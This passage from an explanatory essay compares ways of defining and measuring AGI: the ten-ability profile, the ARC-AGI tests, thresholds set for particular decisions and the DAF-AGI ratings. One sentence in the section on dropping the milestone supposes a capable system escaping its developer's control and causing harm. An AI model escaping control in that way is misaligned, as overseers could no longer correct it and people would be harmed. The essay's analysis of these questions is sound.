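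The list comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from about a century of test results. It puts the general factor at the top, broad abilities below it, and more than 80 narrow ones at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory domains, including smell and touch. They wanted to measure only mental abilities.

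| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
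| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The profile of scores is much more informative than the total. A model with full marks in everything except storing new memories would score 90%, which sounds very close to AGI, but it could not learn a job because it would forget each day's training. The total can hide such a gap because a missing ability lowers it by only 10 percentage points. This problem disappears at exactly 100%, which requires full marks in every ability.

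The mathematics row measures something very different from Nobel-level performance. GPT-5 already had full marks in 2025, so proving the Riemann hypothesis would not have raised its score. The scores are more than a year old, and current models would probably do better on several rows.

The profile handles most of the six cases well as a stand-in for general intelligence. AlphaFold would score close to zero, electricity would score zero, and an unreleased system could qualify if its developer tested it. But the profile doesn't quite meet the second demand. A blind historian has general intelligence but would lose most or all of the marks for visual processing. A typical adult who never studied calculus would also lose marks, because the mathematics score includes calculus.

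Hendrycks and colleagues' test should be fairly hard to game because it lists task types instead of fixed questions, and they let anyone make up new tasks of each type. But two examiners could choose different tasks and give the same model different scores.

### Learning new skills

A more basic objection to all such scores is that they don't separate what a system can learn from what it has already seen. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, point out that nobody considers an adult unintelligent for not knowing a subject they have never encountered. A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because its training never covered the material, and the score alone can't show which. Subasioglu and Subasioglu use this argument against Chen and colleagues, who infer general intelligence from a series of increasingly difficult tests. Adding tests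 to the series doesn't strengthen that inference if the tests don't all measure the same thing.

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI tests, avoids the problem by defining intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills. Suppose two programs reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, one after ten games and the other after ten million. They would score the same on an ordinary test, but Chollet would call the first far more intelligent. Chen and colleagues take the opposite view, saying that it doesn't matter how long a chess master took to learn.

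The ARC-AGI tests use puzzles that people find easy and that a model shouldn't be able to answer from memory. Systems that had mastered the first version scored in the low single digits on the second when ARC Prize released it, and the best entry in the 2025 competition reached 24%. The third version replaces static puzzles with games in which a model must explore and adapt (ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*).

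GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on that version in the standard set-up, at a cost of $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The AGI Society reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. The measure that best fits Chollet's definition is the number of tries needed to master something new, and by that measure Astra is already more efficient than most people at these games. Its cost is much less impressive, since $26,000 would pay a person $20 an hour for 1,300 hours.

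Counting actions is also flawed, because it ignores what a model learned before the game began. Each game is new to the model, but it may have trained on thousands of similar ones, in which case it would need few moves to work out the new one, as an experienced player would. ARC Prize is therefore right to say that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Aguilera Briones similarly objects that the benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. Its defenders reply that the puzzles are diverse and easy for people, so failing them reveals a real gap in ability. That is a good reason to treat success on ARC-AGI as necessary for AGI, but not as sufficient.

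Chollet's approach meets the second demand better than the three main criteria do, because a typical adult passes the test. It also comes close to meeting the fourth, but only because ARC Prize keeps replacing the test. Each replacement sets a new threshold to reach, but makes the old scores hard to compare with the new ones.

### Separate thresholds for separate decisions

People who need to make a decision can avoid defining general intelligence. A hospital that wants to know whether an AI can read X-rays safely can test it on X-rays. A government worried about computer attacks can set a threshold for an AI's ability to break into well-defended systems, regardless of its unrelated abilities. OpenAI and Microsoft similarly stopped linking payments to AGI and chose a date and a total cap instead.

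Aguilera Briones adds that people can use a vague definition to coordinate, but a forecaster needs one that follows a measurable trend. False alarms are acceptable in a definition that triggers precautions, but not in one used to settle a public dispute. The first two demands on a stand-in therefore conflict in practice, and the right balance between them depends on the decision being made.

Separate thresholds meet the third and fourth demands better than any general one, because a narrow test can come early and a designer can change it without reopening the question of what intelligence is. But somebody has to think of each danger or use beforehand, and a general system may do something nobody listed. That is a reason to keep a broad measure, such as the ten-ability profile, alongside the narrow ones. An unexpected rise in several abilities at once would be a good reason to look for risks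 that the specific tests missed.

### Scoring the definitions

Aguilera Briones has also compared the definitions, using a procedure called DAF-AGI. It rates each definition as low, partial or high on five questions: whether it gives a clear test, whether it requires breadth, whether it states what role autonomy plays, whether it specifies the comparison group, and whether its meaning stays the same over time.

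| Type of definition | Clear test | Breadth | Autonomy stated | Comparison group | Stable over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than people at chosen tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Paid work (OpenAI's charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels of AGI (Google DeepMind) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Profile of abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
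| Learning new skills (Chollet) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| No threshold at all | Low | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored |

No definition rates high on everything, and the scored examples don't include Amodei's, Hassabis's or Nadella's criterion. Aguilera Briones then applies the definitions to the common argument that AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult at many tasks. Only the first type of definition could support this claim, and only if one accepts the chosen tasks as broad enough. Hendrycks and colleagues also use a well-educated adult as their standard but require parity in every ability, so the claim fails on their definition. The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, before Astra, but the logical point still holds.

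The ratings deserve less weight than the reasoning because one person chose the definitions, wrote the questions and did all the scoring. Aguilera Briones admits this and says that nobody has yet tested whether independent scorers would agree. The Google DeepMind levels get only "partial" for having a clear test because they came without a ready-made set of benchmarks. Hendrycks and colleagues also say that their definition is not a dataset, but it gets "high" on the grounds that psychologists have a century of experience in designing such tests for people. A second scorer could reasonably have given both the same mark.

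### Whether to drop the milestone

Some critics think the search for a better threshold should stop. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that no level of capability will have sudden effects on the world. They contrast AGI with the first nuclear weapon, whose explosion left no doubt that it worked. The economic effects of AI depend on products, habits and institutions, which take years to change after a capability appears. An announcement that AGI has arrived would therefore not help a business plan or a government decide what to regulate.

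In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues argue that the term "AGI" creates an illusion of agreement among people who want different things. They also think that choosing a goal for AI is partly a choice about values, which engineers shouldn't make alone. They would prefer researchers to pursue several more specific goals and to involve more people in choosing them.

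Both are strong arguments against using AGI as a trigger. Narayanan and Kapoor's is supported by what happened in September 2026, when Brockman and Huang announced that AGI had arrived and it was hard to say what anybody should do differently. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weaker against a safety official's concerns. Slow adoption doesn't guarantee slow effects, because a capable system that escapes its developer's control could do harm before any business had adopted it.

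The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving replies to this kind of criticism that a destination can be real even if its boundary is vague. No exact line marks where someone driving from Edinburgh arrives in London. Two passengers may disagree about whether London starts at the ring road or at the first Underground station, but they can agree that they are getting closer and haven't arrived yet. Similarly, people can prepare for AGI without settling whether it means Legg's minimal version or his full one.

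The reply works only if progress toward one definition is roughly progress toward the others as well. While that holds, it hardly matters which definition people have in mind, and it may have held while the scores on most benchmarks rose together. But a system could come much closer to Einstein's originality without bringing 10% growth any nearer, or transform office work without having one original idea. People who mean these different things by AGI will therefore eventually have to say which one they mean.
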